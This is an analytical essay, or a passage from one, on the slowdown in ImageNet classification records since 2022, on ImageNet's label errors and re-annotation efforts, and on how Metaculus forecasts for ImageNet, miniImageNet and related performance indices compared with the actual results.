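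Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the validation photographs. They ran 19 models to suggest labels and chose six whose suggestions covered 97.1% of the labels that experts had given to a sample of 256 photographs. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For each of the remaining 24,889 photographs, five people judged whether each suggested label was present. The researchers combined these answers using a statistical method that allowed for how often each person made mistakes. The new set, ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 because they had no labels left. Under ReaL, a model's first guess is correct if it matches any of the photograph's labels.

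The original labels score only 90.02% under ReaL. Noisy Student (90.55%) and BiT-L (90.54%) had already beaten that in 2020. Gains in top-1 accuracy had also become less meaningful. An extra point of top-1 accuracy went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. If the stronger half's ratio still held in 2021, the record's 1.8-point gain by January 2022 corresponded to about 0.9 points on ReaL.

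Some of the gains came from learning the annotators' habits. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the recorded one about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. Ambiguous labels therefore don't put a fixed limit on top-1 accuracy, because a model can learn from the training photographs which correct label is usually recorded.

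The same is true of labels that are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven people to relabel the whole validation set, with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of 1,886 photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 classes and about 4,150 that show a different class from the one recorded. A third of all the photographs have more than one valid label.

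If the 12% figure is right, a model that gave a correct answer for every photograph would have a top-1 accuracy of at most 88%. PeCo, the model behind the January 2022 result, slightly exceeded that, so it must have reproduced some of the wrong labels. EVA-02, one of the most accurate models in Volkov and colleagues' tests, gave a correct answer for about a third of the 4,150 photographs with wrong labels. Its overall scores imply that it too reproduced wrong labels, on at least another third.

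Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) puts it at about 20%. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, cites an earlier study that found at least 5.8%. If 5.8% of labels are wrong, a model that was always right could score about 94%, provided it also guessed which of several valid labels was recorded. Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not experts on animal species, and their work is still being checked, so the 12% figure is not final either.

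Models also make real mistakes. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every remaining error of a few top models, using labels that already allowed several answers. The best models scored above 97% on those labels. According to Peychev and colleagues, 298 of the 676 supposed errors were correct or ambiguous, or came from faulty labels. But human reviewers judged about 40% to be obvious mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues turned 68 of these photographs into a small test, ImageNet-Major, on which a good model should be almost perfect.

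Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review in 2023 and applied it to 962 models. Their program gives each error the mildest explanation that fits. It first checks whether the classes overlap, as when a model labels an African elephant a "tusker", which is another ImageNet class. It then checks whether the model named a different object in the photograph, and then whether it confused two similar classes, such as a cornet and a French horn. After a few more checks, it counts the remaining errors as severe failures. Naming an unrecorded object in the photograph accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors. But severe failures became much rarer as top-1 accuracy rose, so a higher score still meant a better model.

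Images that models repeatedly misclassify are especially likely to be mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that every model in a group misclassified, and estimates that between 36% and 44% of them have a wrong label. ImageNet's remaining errors are probably harder to remove than the earlier ones, but a forecaster who extrapolates past gains in accuracy assumes they are equally easy.

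### The record since January 2022

The record for models trained with extra data has hardly moved. CoAtNet held it in January 2022 with 90.88%. In March 2022, researchers reached 90.98% with a "model soup", which averages the parameters of several trained versions of a network. CoCa, a model with 2.1 billion parameters that learned from images and text, reached 91.0% that May. Its gain over CoAtNet was 0.12 points, or 60 more photographs classified correctly.

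Later and larger models on OpenCodePapers did not beat CoCa. One with 6.5 billion parameters scored 90.1% in March 2023, and one from November 2024 scored 89.5%. Codesota still ranked CoCa first in April 2026. According to Codesota's *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the benchmark is saturated and its record has not improved meaningfully for more than two years.

These catalogues are incomplete, so someone may have published a higher score. Codesota's list omits both the model soups and CoAtNet. Wizwand, another catalogue, has two entries for ImageNet-1K, with records of 90.88% and 90.94%, both below CoCa's score. A missing score of 92% would change the assessment of the December 2024 forecast.

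Progress without extra data seems to have been almost as slow. The best candidate to succeed PeCo's 88.3% is ViTAE-H, which OpenCodePapers lists at 88.5% in February 2022. Its entry mentions a method of pre-training on unlabelled photographs, but does not make clear whether all the photographs came from ImageNet-1K. If some came from elsewhere, PeCo probably still holds the record.

One likely reason for the slowdown is that the leading developers now build general models, which they don't tune to ImageNet's labels. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, and it scored only 72.54% on the original labels and 77.64% on the corrected ones. EVA-02 gained almost nothing from the corrections. Both tests left out the photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes.

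### The forecasts for December 2024 and December 2026

The community medians for both dates are above the best scores in these catalogues:

| Target date | Community median | Best score found, extra data allowed | Best score found, no extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2024 | 91.9% | 91.0% | 88.3% or 88.5% |
| 14 December 2026 | 93.7% | 91.0% | 88.3% or 88.5% |

The December 2024 forecast was probably about 0.9 points too high if extra data counts, and it was at least 3.4 points too high if not. For December 2026, the gaps are 2.7 points with extra data and at least 5.2 points without it.

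The questions' title does not specify whether extra data counts, but the forecasts are high enough to suggest that many forecasters assumed it did. On the January 2022 question, the crowd expected the record without extra data to rise by about 0.4 points in ten months. That record would have had to rise about three times as fast for almost four years to reach the 91.9% forecast for December 2024. The record with extra data started from about 90%, so it could have reached 91.9% at a rate much closer to the one the crowd expected on the January 2022 question.

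The December 2024 median implies 10% fewer errors than CoCa made, and the December 2026 median of 93.7% implies 30% fewer. The 2026 median would be very hard to reach if 12% of the labels are wrong, because even a model that matched every correct label would also have to reproduce almost half of the wrong ones.

The December 2024 question appears to be unresolved. In late 2025, almost a year after the target date, Metaculus still showed a median for it and no result, although it had already resolved its miniImageNet question for December 2024. The remaining questions in the ImageNet group may resolve together, since Metaculus has scheduled the whole group for resolution on 13 December 2026.

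The age of these forecasts is also uncertain. Metaculus marks the group as closed for forecasting, ahead of its nominal closing date. Two related questions about December 2026 closed in February and April 2025. If the ImageNet group closed at about the same time, forecasters had almost three years to notice that CoCa's score had not been beaten. Some probably entered a forecast in 2021 and never came back to it.

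### The Image Classification Performance Index and miniImageNet

Metaculus had no ImageNet question for February 2023, but it resolved two related questions for that date. One was about its Image Classification Performance Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks into one number that can exceed 100. Metaculus gave the formula in the fine print of each question, but the titles do not name the benchmarks or their weights, so a point on the index has no simple equivalent in ImageNet accuracy.

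The table sets the index's three known results against the median forecasts, with both versions of the two disputed figures:

| Target date | Median forecast | Result, Metaculus | Result, Prieto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 115.47 | 118.29 | 120.87 |
| 14 January 2022 | 123.46 | 121.13 | 123.71 |
| 14 February 2023 | 130.87 | 128.94 | 128.94 |

The June 2021 forecast was too low by either figure. The median forecast for January 2022 was 0.25 percentage points too low by Prieto's figure, but 2.33 points too high by Metaculus's. The February 2023 forecast was 1.93 points too high.

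By Metaculus' own figures, forecasters therefore went from underestimating the index to overestimating it within a year. These figures also weaken the evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmarks in general. With Metaculus' figure for January 2022, 21 of the 32 benchmark results are above the 50th percentile, instead of 22. A fair coin flipped 32 times would give at least 21 heads about 5.5% of the time, and at least 22 heads about 2.5% of the time.

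The index forecast for December 2026 looks far too high. Metaculus gives a median of 204, with half the probability between 176 and 247. According to Metaculus' figures, the index rose about 11 points between June 2021 and February 2023. At that pace, it would reach only about 153 by December 2026. The forecast could still be right if the index's formula gives more weight to gains near a benchmark's ceiling.

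The second question was about miniImageNet. The record accuracy was 84.81% in both June 2021 and January 2022, slightly above the median forecasts of 82.97% and 83.71%. But the median forecast for February 2023 was 89.93%, almost four points above the result of 86.11%.

The forecasts for December 2024 were also too high. Their median on Metaculus was 88.07% and their lower quartile was 86.56%, but the result was again 86.11%. Forecasting stayed open until March 2023, and anyone who checked the record in the last month could have seen that it was still about two points below the median. The latest Metaculus estimate for December 2026 is 90.5% for models without extra data, which is more than four points above the December 2024 record.

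### Short-range and long-range forecasts

On the image-classification benchmarks, forecasts were too low for the nearest dates and mostly too high for the distant ones. Prieto's data on the tournament's other image benchmarks can be used to check whether this pattern was general. The table shows the result minus the median forecast, so a positive number means progress was faster than forecast. It uses Metaculus' own results for the classification index.

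| Benchmark | June 2021 | January 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.25 | +1.39 | – |
| miniImageNet | +1.84 | +1.10 | −3.82 |
| Image Classification Performance Index | +2.82 | −2.33 | −1.93 |
| COCO | +1.34 | +4.44 | +1.91 |
| Cityscapes | +0.96 | +0.99 | +0.40 |
| PASCAL-Context | +1.55 | – | +5.31 |
| Object Detection Performance Index | −0.48 | −1.19 | +0.99 |

The pattern does not hold outside classification. On the object detection and image segmentation benchmarks, every February 2023 result was above the median forecast. On the object-detection index, the pattern was reversed, with forecasts too high for the first two dates and too low for the third.

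Long-range forecasts thus seem to have been too high mainly where records stalled. Two language benchmarks in Prieto's data fit this explanation. On SQuAD 2.0, the median forecast rose from 90.74 for June 2021 to 91.85 for February 2023, while the record did not change. On WikiSQL, the median rose from 87.83% to 91.6%, while the record stayed at 87.8%. In both cases, forecasters reasonably expected more progress over a longer period.

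The effect of the forecast horizon also can't be separated from that of the resolution date. Every forecast made a few months ahead was for June 2021, and every forecast made two years ahead was for February 2023. If computer vision had an unusually good year in 2021, the short-range forecasts would look too low for that reason alone.
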